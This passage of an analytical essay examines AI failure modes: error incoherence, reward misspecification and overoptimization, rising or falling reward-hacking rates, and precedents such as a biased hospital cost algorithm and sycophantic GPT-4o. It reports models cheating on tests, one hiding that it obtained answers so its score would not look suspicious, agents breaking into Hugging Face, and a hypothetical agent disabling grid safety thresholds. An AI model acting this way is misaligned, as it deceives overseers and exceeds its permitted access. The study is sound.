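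The team revised its blog post, and one researcher apologized for sloppy parts of the original. The new version uses the term "error incoherence" and adds that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which makes open-ended or hidden goals hard to study. The team also changed a point that had begun "This shifts alignment priorities" to say "We should worry relatively more about reward hacking". The prediction about industrial accidents remains in both the post and the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference.

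The researchers did not accept all of the criticism. RobertM had argued that larger models were as coherent or more coherent in most of the experiments on model size. One of the researchers replied that two of three settings showed a robust link between greater intelligence and more incoherent errors. Those two settings were the 2023 opinion survey and the small trained optimizers. Only the third covered actual language models, and its results were mixed. The evidence that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors is much stronger than the evidence for a link with model size.

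A commenter called even the result on length trivial, arguing that models make more mistakes on complex tasks and nobody expects them to have more wrong goals there. The commenter assumed that mistakes are inconsistent. But the result was not inevitable, because on a single task scored 0 or 1, greater difficulty lowers the success rate and therefore lowers error incoherence.

### How higher accuracy can raise the ratio

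The increase in error incoherence with model size on hard questions may come largely from how the study calculated it. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. When each answer is a single letter, as in these tests, the logarithmic measure treats a model's most common answer almost as if it were the model's only typical answer. If that answer is right, the bias nearly vanishes and all remaining error counts as variance.

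Graham and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical results. A model that gives the right answer eight times in nine has an error incoherence of 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine, and the right one once, scores 0.125. The simple formula would give 0.89 and 0.11, so the logarithmic measure widens a gap that already existed.

Over a set of questions, the result is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times. Each model gives the same wrong answer every time on some questions and is usually right on the rest.

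| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions it always gets wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy on the other questions | 80% | 90% |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 120 | 95 |
| Wrong answers | 520 | 145 |
| Error incoherence | 23% | 66% |

The larger model changes its answer less often, but its error incoherence is almost three times as high because it correctly answers most of the questions that the smaller one always gets wrong. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

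They then measured inconsistency in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In all three families, the largest model was less inconsistent than the smallest on all four measures, both on the hardest fifth of MMLU questions and on GPQA.

These findings are compatible with the original ones. Larger models can be less erratic overall even if a larger share of their remaining errors is erratic. The ratio helps predict what a failure will look like. The other measures are more useful for predicting how often a model will do something erratic, and they improve with size. The reanalysis leaves little reason to think that greater capability itself makes language models more erratic, but it doesn't cover the result on reasoning length.

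### Newer models

Graham and colleagues also tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some as recent as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short, open-ended questions on which a sensible model should have no reason to contradict itself, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They tried to exclude questions that have several reasonable readings and questions on which the model has no preference but must pick something. Each model answered every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the answers so that no single speaker could sincerely hold answers from two different groups.

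If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread of a model's answers is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ × ln *p*ₖ

and *e* raised to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions. It is 1 when all the answers agree and 2 when they split evenly between two positions. The 16 models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, and each gave compatible answers every time on 71% to 94% of the questions.

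This is good evidence that recent models seldom contradict themselves on clear questions. It doesn't replicate or refute the main result of the hot mess study, because the questions were short and didn't involve long reasoning or a series of actions. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they warn that a good result doesn't prove a model is coherent.

Models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code took an average of about 2.4 different positions per question, and it gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. A version trained to exploit the stated measure of success in its tasks was also among the least consistent. Researchers use such models to study how narrow training can change a model's character, but these results suggest that the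 training may leave a model without any stable character.

Some of the inconsistency may arise because narrow training damaged the models' general abilities. On a standard set of math problems, the insecure-code model lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and the metric-exploiting model lost 20. But other narrowly trained models contradicted themselves more without losing any math ability. For models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency. Models that learn to cheat during a company's much more varied training may therefore be more consistent than these experimental ones.

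Consistency can also mean that a model's probability estimates fit together. If a model assigns a 50% chance to a strike, and an 80% chance to a late delivery with a strike and 20% without one, it should put the overall chance of a late delivery at 50%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) measures departures from this rule in recent models and separates noise, which changes with the wording of the question, from departures that persist. The persistent share was largest for DeepSeek's model, at 44%, so noise accounted for more than half of the variation in every model tested. Larger departures were also associated with less accurate answers. Averaging several answers would remove most of the inconsistency in the GLM model but leave much of it in DeepSeek's.

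## How harm changes with capability under each kind of failure

Averaging can cancel scattered errors, and greater skill usually makes errors rarer, but neither corrects a wrong goal. A more skilled agent that is trying to repair a billing program will break refunds less often. If it is only trying to make the tests pass, the same skill helps it get around locked files and write fake fixes that reviewers miss.

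Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make this argument for a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The system compares many sequences of actions and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. A better transition model reduces errors, but it also makes the system better at reaching the wrong states if the reward model is biased. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures that normally improve generalization can be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong.

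These parts aren't neatly separated in language models. Training that improves a model's foresight may also improve its grasp of what users want, and could make its goal better or worse. The argument is therefore only about the effect of greater skill if the goal stays wrong, and doesn't establish how often that will happen.

Misuse also becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, since a better agent is more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Shah and colleagues warn that AI could give its users weapons expertise and a large workforce, so that many more people could do severe harm. How much the danger grows depends on whether the same technology helps defenders as much as attackers.

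Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. A mistake involves no adversary, so they expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. Such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They concede that this is partly because they set a very high bar for "severe", namely significant harm to humanity, so their claim is compatible with many smaller accidents.

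### A score that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete score for long enough does unlimited damage. Suppose the billing agent divides 10 units of computing time between new features, which its score counts, and refund checks, which its score omits. If it spends *f* units on features and *c* on checks, the company's loss is

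loss = 2^(5 − *f*) + 2^(5 − *c*)

The first term is the cost of missing features, and the second is the cost of faulty refunds. Each unit of time taken from either activity doubles the corresponding cost.

| Time on features (scored) | Time on refund checks (not scored) | Cost of missing features | Cost of faulty refunds | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
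| 8 | 2 | 0.1 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | −2 | 0.01 | 128 | 128 |

The negative number means the agent has removed existing protections to free up computing time. Its score improves with every row. The company benefits at first because it had too few features, but then loses more and more. The agent's score does not reward it for protecting refunds, though the agent has no aim of preventing them.

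The theorem covers any number of things people value and any score that rises with some of them and ignores the rest. It depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | In the billing example | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score omits something people value | It ignores refund checks | The score covers everything that matters |
| Everything people value uses up shared resources | Features and checks both take computing time | Better checks save time on features |
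| Extreme trade-offs eventually become bad ones | Each lost unit of checking doubles the cost | The cost of faulty refunds levels off |
| The omitted thing can fall very low | The agent can remove existing protections | The company locks in a minimum level of checking |
| The system keeps pursuing the same score | Nobody intervenes | Someone stops the agent or changes its score |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing a score that includes only two of these eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started, whichever two it includes.

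They also study two possible solutions. The first is to require the system to leave everything outside the score unchanged, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. But this is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything that matters. The second is to have people keep updating the score. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system might give up something valuable for a tiny gain as soon as it starts, and the only safe choice is to leave it off. But if the system never wastes resources, people can put what currently matters most into the score, run the system briefly, and then revise the score. Each step brings an improvement as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than people can respond and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the score.

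The theorem is about how far optimization goes, so it relates to capability only indirectly. A more capable system would probably optimize further, and so reach a later row of the table, before anyone stopped it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that acts at random with one that understands its environment and maximizes a fixed score for outcomes. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A very capable agent, scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests, might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score would improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would grow.

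Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about human preferences a safe score must contain:

information ≥ *D* / *a*

Here *a* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. *D* is the gap between the required level of safety and the level the agent would achieve with a score unrelated to human preferences.

The result is alarming only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or hard to reach. In a simple version of the model, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the designer wants a 50% chance of a safe one, and any particular outcome is attainable one time in a million. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be impractically large, because describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and the designer might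 need millions or billions of alternatives.

Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In practice, someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. An extension lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The researchers also prove that even a score with little information can be useful if the agent's power to optimize it is limited enough.

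### Early experiments with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests how skill interacts with a flawed reward in small simulations. The researchers built nine flawed rewards across four settings (road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on each, and measured the agents' performance by the true reward. Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse true performance, and in four of these, the agents' behavior changed abruptly as their neural networks grew.

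In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks merged the cars, which slightly slowed the highway traffic, while agents with larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because there were many more cars on the highway and they no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck. This change would have been hard to predict from the behavior of the smaller networks.

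Greater skill did not always make outcomes worse. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true objective was a high game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Even when an agent is skilled, pursuing a flawed reward can still improve results on the true objective.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then optimize a language model for the reward model's score. To avoid collecting vast numbers of human judgments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They treated the large model's score as the true one, so the study measured agreement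 with that model, which may have been wrong about what people want.

In one method, called best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favorite. The true score follows the curve

*R* = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behavior, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and then falls. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, it falls to about 0.66. For training by reward, the equation differs slightly, but the true score also rises and then falls.

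Optimizing the same flawed score further eventually did harm, but using a larger language model did not add to that harm. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same distance from their original behavior, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same for both. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization. Larger reward models, which are more capable scorers, gave better results.

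### Later work on reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall when developers trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, so greater capability helped in this respect.

More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%. The amount of optimization the data can support grows with the logarithm itself, so it would roughly double. The formula closely matched experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons, with preferences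 supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model.

Size alone doesn't make a reward model hard to fool. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model. On average, the models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit. These results don't conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared models of the same design trained on the same data, because these eight came from different families.

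### More actions, more errors

Greater skill lowers an agent's error rate, but not necessarily its number of errors. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 5% makes 50 errors. If a better agent has an error rate of 0.5% but takes 20,000 actions, it makes 100. The total doubles because the number of actions grew twentyfold while the error rate fell only tenfold.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. It estimated that code changes per developer rose to 1.8 times the earlier level, while changes made to undo earlier ones rose to 1.4 times. Reversals therefore fell by about 22% as a share of all changes, even though their number rose by 40%.

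Reversals are only a rough measure of errors, and the company's review process also changed. Each human reviewer handled roughly twice as many changes, approvals without comment became more common, and automated review replaced some of the human checking. Some errors that a reviewer would once have caught may have gone unnoticed. This is a problem for Shah and colleagues' confidence in safety engineering, which works only if organizations keep doing it as the volume of work grows.

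A larger number of small errors may be tolerable if people can correct them. Such errors are more worrying in tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Shah and colleagues' example of an agent that overloads a power line shows how a single error could cut off power to many people.

If each action has an independent probability *q* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *N* actions is

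1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each action has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, 100,000 actions carry about a 10% chance of disaster. If the risk per action falls tenfold but the number of actions rises twentyfold, the chance increases to about 18%. Errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model can share a blind spot and make the same mistake in many places at once.

Better systems therefore won't automatically reduce the total harm from errors. Severe harm may still be less likely to come from mistakes than from competent pursuit of wrong goals. Even a large power failure falls well short of severe harm to humanity, and a grid operator can add circuit breakers and checks that a system making an honest mistake won't try to get around.

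### Do stronger models cheat more?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Gray Swan's tests, some of the strongest models cheated least. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps between visible and hidden test results for weaker models, although inability may explain part of those gaps. But Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased as OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable.

These findings can all be true, because they concern models at different stages. The o3 snapshots had received no safety training, whereas companies usually try to train bad behavior out of the models they release. Comparisons of released models therefore combine the effects of capability and the developer's safety work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, does not infer a general effect of model size from differences in cheating rates.

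Task difficulty further complicates the comparison. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more as the games became harder. Thaman found that the average cheating rate in chains of five tasks was 8.1% for complex data and software tasks, such as searching logs or training a prediction model, and 2.3% for much simpler exercises. A more capable model has less to gain from cheating on any given task because the task is easier for it. But people will give such a model harder tasks, so its cheating rate in actual use may fall more slowly than on a fixed benchmark, or not at all.

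A falling rate could also mean that the cheating has become harder to detect. Ngo and colleagues warned that penalizing a model for the misbehavior that supervisors catch may teach it subtler misbehavior. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the language model that checks for cheating may miss some cases. If stronger models hide their cheating better, such a check will miss more of it, and the measured rate will overstate their improvement.

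### How much damage one case can do

Even an accurate cheating rate doesn't measure harm. The expected damage is

number of jobs × share with cheating × average damage per case

Suppose two agents each do 1,000 jobs. The weaker one cheats in 10% of them, causing an average of $100 in damage each time, while the stronger one cheats in 1%, causing an average of $10,000. The stronger agent cheats a tenth as often but does $100,000 of damage in total, compared with $10,000 for the weaker one.

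Anthropic's Claude Mythos suggests that cheating can become less frequent but more skilled. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the Mythos report in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a less capable model might not have obtained the answers or thought to disguise its success.

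OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which is a clearer example of damage that depends on skill. The LessWrong post *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* identifies the agents as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can find and exploit real security flaws, and OpenAI had made them less likely than usual to refuse to carry out cyberattacks. A weaker model with the same inclination to cheat would probably have failed to get in and done little harm beyond wasting a test run.

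Damage also depends on what an agent can reach, so developers can limit it without knowing the agent's goal. An agent confined to a copy of a database can delete only the copy. Confinement protects well against errors, because a mistaken agent has no reason to look for a way out. Against an agent with a wrong goal, it works only while the agent can't get past the barrier. More capable AI can help here too, since Shah and colleagues expect monitoring systems to improve along with the agents they monitor.

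## Whether skilled pursuit of a wrong goal is a new category

Employers also limit what their staff can access, partly because people sometimes chase a bonus or a target at the organization's expense. In that sense, skilled pursuit of a wrong goal is very old. Whether AI adds anything new depends on what it is compared with. Machine learning researchers have long known of systems that learn the wrong thing and do it well, and companies have for years sold software built around the wrong target. But much of that software could only produce a score or a list, and people decided what to do with it.

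### Learning the wrong cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many failures of image and language models come from learning shortcuts, which are rules that work on standard tests but fail when conditions change. In a small demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network relied on position instead of shape, and it did no better than chance once the researchers controlled for position.

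A more serious example is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. If 80% of the scans from one hospital show pneumonia, and only 10% of an equal number from another do, a program that uses only the token can get 85% right without learning anything about lungs, but it would be useless at a third hospital with no familiar token.

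The CoinRun agent fits this description, since running to the right worked until the researchers moved the coin. Goal misgeneralization could therefore be another name for shortcut learning in systems that act. Geirhos and colleagues don't consider shortcuts new either. They list several older terms for the problem and describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colors of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They also remark that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", which is equally true of intended goals.

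One reply is that the CoinRun agent has to choose a long series of moves to suit each new level, whereas the star-and-moon network gives a single answer per picture and has no obstacles to get around. Calling the agent's habit of going right a shortcut explains what it learned to head for, but not the skill with which it gets there. This reply is stronger than the claim that a wrong goal does more damage than a wrong cue. The agent that followed a misleading guide did score far worse than a random one, but the star-and-moon network would also get nearly every picture wrong if someone swapped the corners.

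Skilled pursuit of a wrong goal was already familiar in machine learning before coding agents. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a public list of more than 70 cases in which AI systems satisfied the letter of an objective but missed its purpose. Most of the clear ones come from toy settings, such as the boat-racing game. Any novelty must therefore lie in what such systems can do once people rely on them.

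### A program that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented precedent in deployed software is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

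The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the program's risk score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among equally sick patients, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on those who were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several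 likely reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

The effect follows from simple arithmetic:

cost = number of illnesses × spending per illness

If spending per illness is about a fifth lower for one group, a patient in that group with 4.8 illnesses costs as much as a patient in the other group with 3.8. A perfect predictor of cost would give both patients the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health", so greater skill at predicting cost, the task the manufacturer set, would not have helped.

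The usual tests did not reveal the fault either. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, which was the program's wrong target. Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

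Changing the target worked much better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors in the same way on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic illnesses. The manufacturer then confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, or by 84%.

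The manufacturer chose the wrong target, though it had some reason to, because one purpose of the extra care was to save money. The program did nothing to reach that target. It issued a number that hospitals and doctors acted on, and it would have kept issuing the number even if every doctor had ignored it. The case is a precedent for a wrong target surviving testing and harming many people, but hardly for a program pursuing such a target.

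### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system comes closer to pursuing a goal, because what it shows people affects what it observes next. It offers an item, records the response and adjusts its next offer. The company behind it picks something easy to measure, such as clicks or viewing time, as a stand-in for what users value.

Some researchers have suggested that a system trained to get clicks could improve its score by changing its users. If people with extreme political views are easier to predict, for example, it might gradually show users more one-sided material. This remains a hypothesis. The strategy would be clever, but the system wouldn't need to plan it, since training strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before more clicks.

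The target may not be wrong from the owner's point of view. A company that sells advertising may want people to keep watching, whether or not they are glad afterwards that they did. The system then does what the company wants, and any harm falls on the users. Whether the goal is wrong depends on whose intentions count. This question usually doesn't arise with coding agents, because the programmer who owns the code is also the one who wants it repaired.

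### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's intentions were clearer in April 2025, because it had already told its model not to flatter people. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

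OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

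OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that these users were more likely to return each day, which had become an important measure within the company. But the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a chat channel to discuss it. On either account, OpenAI trusted the metrics over its testers, and it later called this the wrong decision.

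This case is closer to competent pursuit of a wrong goal than the cost program was. The model could answer with less flattery, as earlier versions had, and OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt. The model also affected people directly through what it wrote. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that it planned to bring users back or tried a different approach on those who disliked flattery. A tendency to agree, strengthened by reward, is enough to explain what happened.

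The harm from flattery went beyond those few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how much the chatbot contributed. They also can't all be due to the withdrawn update, because the March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in math, science and coding.

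### Would developers catch a wrong goal before release?

Hadshar gives a reason to expect that many systems with wrong goals will never reach the public. In realistic settings, such systems often fail at their tasks too. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer learns that a ruler in the photograph means the tumor is malignant. It will perform badly on more varied photographs, and nobody will want to use it. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* quotes a related 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that customers and regulators would put huge pressure on companies to get rid of unaligned systems.

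Hadshar's argument is about goal misgeneralization, and in 2023 she had found no real-world harm from it. She classed the cost program as specification gaming, which is closely related to reward misspecification, and considered the evidence for specification gaming strong, even outside the laboratory. The difference matters because poor performance warns developers of a wrong goal only if their tests measure what they really want. The cost program and the flattering update both did well on tests that shared their faults.

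A wrong goal can also affect an agent's behavior too rarely to make the product useless. An agent that properly fixes most programs and tampers with the tests only on the hardest jobs is still worth paying for. Its buyers might not notice the problem until they have relied on it for some time.

Customer pressure can push a company either away from flattering models or toward them. Complaints from OpenAI's most vocal users helped end the flattering update within days. But when the company introduced the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, other users felt they had lost a friend. According to Fortune (2026), these users saved GPT-4o from retirement once, then protested again when OpenAI set a final date of February 13, 2026. By then only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users chose it each day, though that could still mean 100,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the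 head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily use by 5%.

### Does it matter whether the goal is real?

A more philosophical objection is that an AI system's goal is only an observer's description, so a new category of goals would just be a new way of talking. Hadshar points out that the known examples of goal misgeneralization show only what the systems did. Researchers couldn't tell whether a system had learned a goal or was following a rule of thumb that looked like one.

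Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a stronger version of this view, on which even a very advanced AI might follow many competing rules of thumb, each triggered by particular circumstances, and so never pursue anything consistently. They reply that a system can learn to plan even if its training only reinforces actions that have worked, because planning is a flexible way to solve varied problems. They add that rules of thumb can be dangerous by themselves, since training tends to keep the useful ones, and gaining power is useful for many purposes. In *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical work on AI risk, at least one author goes further and takes talk of AI goals "quite literally".

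This dispute can't settle whether the category is new. If an AI system's goals are only descriptions, so are the goals that people ascribe to companies and governments, and those descriptions have proved useful. As with Dennett's lectern, the test is how much the description adds. A hospital learns nothing more from "it wants to predict cost" than from "it predicts cost". But when GitHub suspended the accounts that Claude Mythos 5 had created for its attack, the model looked for another way to register, as anyone who thought its goal was to complete its task would have expected.

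| System | Who set the wrong target | What the system could do | What it did when something blocked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost program | The manufacturer | Give each patient a score | Nothing |
| Recommendation system | The company, if the target was wrong for it | Choose the next item | Offered a different item |
| Flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI, through its mix of rewards | Write replies | No known change of approach |
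| Coding agent that doctors tests | The developers, if training rewarded passing the tests | Run commands and change files | Often tries another method |

Two of the features that make wrong goals worrying are therefore old, since the cost program had both. It passed the ordinary tests, and greater accuracy would not have fixed it. The cost program could do only one thing, so a system that adapts to obstacles is different in kind. But such a system differs only in degree from a recommendation system, and chess programs were adapting to their opponents half a century ago.

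A chess program, however, can reach its goal only through moves in the game, while a coding agent can use any file, account or website within its reach, including many its developers never considered part of the task. This is also a difference of degree, but it is large enough to change which remedies work. The manufacturer of the cost program removed most of the bias by changing one target. Locking the test files helps much less if the agent can make the program recognize the tests instead. And if an agent generally seeks reward, as the experiments on o3 suggest is possible, it may respond to a better scorer only by looking for whatever that scorer still misses.

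### Firms and officials

Human institutions do adapt in this way. In a well-known story, Soviet authorities judged nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the authorities switched to weight, the factories made giant nails that were just as useless. Hadshar cites research on similar behavior in economics, education and health care. A coding agent that finds a new way to pass its tests is doing the same kind of thing as those factory managers, so its behavior is not new.

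OpenAI's decision followed the same pattern. Training reinforced replies that users approved of, and the company then chose the version that kept users coming back, although some staff doubted that this was good for users. The company released a model with a flawed goal because the people checking it had a similar goal.

The episode also shows that institutions are partly protected by having people who disagree and who care about things besides the target. The tone team objected before the launch, and more than 40 current and former employees later spoke to reporters, some anonymously because they feared for their jobs. A thousand copies of one model are less likely to include a dissenter. Developers can partly make up for this by having a different model or a person review the work, so the difference depends on how they use the agents.

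Institutions also restrain each other through courts, competition and, between countries, the threat of retaliation. The authors' reply to a critic of *AI Survival Stories* argues that deterrence requires two sides with roughly comparable power, and that humanity might be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. The reply concedes that nation-states might also cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction over thousands of years.

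Their argument concerns superintelligent AI. Today's developers don't need to deter an agent, because they can usually switch it off and retrain it. For now, then, agents differ from badly run institutions mainly in degree. They act faster and have less internal disagreement, but humans have much more control over them. If that control failed, the comparison with factories and ministries would no longer be very reassuring.

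### How classifications decide the matter

The basic distinction between incompetence and skilled pursuit of a wrong goal is widely accepted. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes a fairly broad consensus that language models could do harm, either because they are not sophisticated enough or because they are sophisticated but difficult to control. But classifications differ in the further distinctions they make, which affects whether skilled pursuit of a wrong goal looks like a new category.

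Bengio and colleagues cover unreliable systems and loss of control in separate parts of their chapter on malfunctions. They define reliability as the degree to which a system works as its developer or user intended. By that definition, an agent that tampers with tests is unreliable. But their list of reliability problems includes hallucination, poor reasoning, unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools and conflicts between agents, but not wrong goals. They explain goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization under loss of control.

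They reserve "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from the unintended behavior of current systems. The agent that doctors its tests today therefore falls between the two parts, because one part explains its behavior and the harm it does belongs in the other.

Loss of control should be kept separate because it requires more than a wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would take sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The setting depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A wrong goal supplies only the harmful tendency, so an agent can have one for years without ever being able to escape human control.

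The cost program appears under neither heading. The 2026 edition of the report focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and omits bias, which the 2025 edition covered. The AI Incident Database would probably classify the program as discrimination. Hadshar classifies it by how it went wrong, as specification gaming. Under Google DeepMind's risk areas, its classification would depend partly on what the program "knew".

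Sorting harms by mechanism therefore shows that widely used software had wrong targets years before coding agents existed, while the category is still hypothetical if harms are sorted by severity. Sorting by the kind of injury, such as discrimination, obscures the question entirely.

### Whether present cases are evidence about future ones

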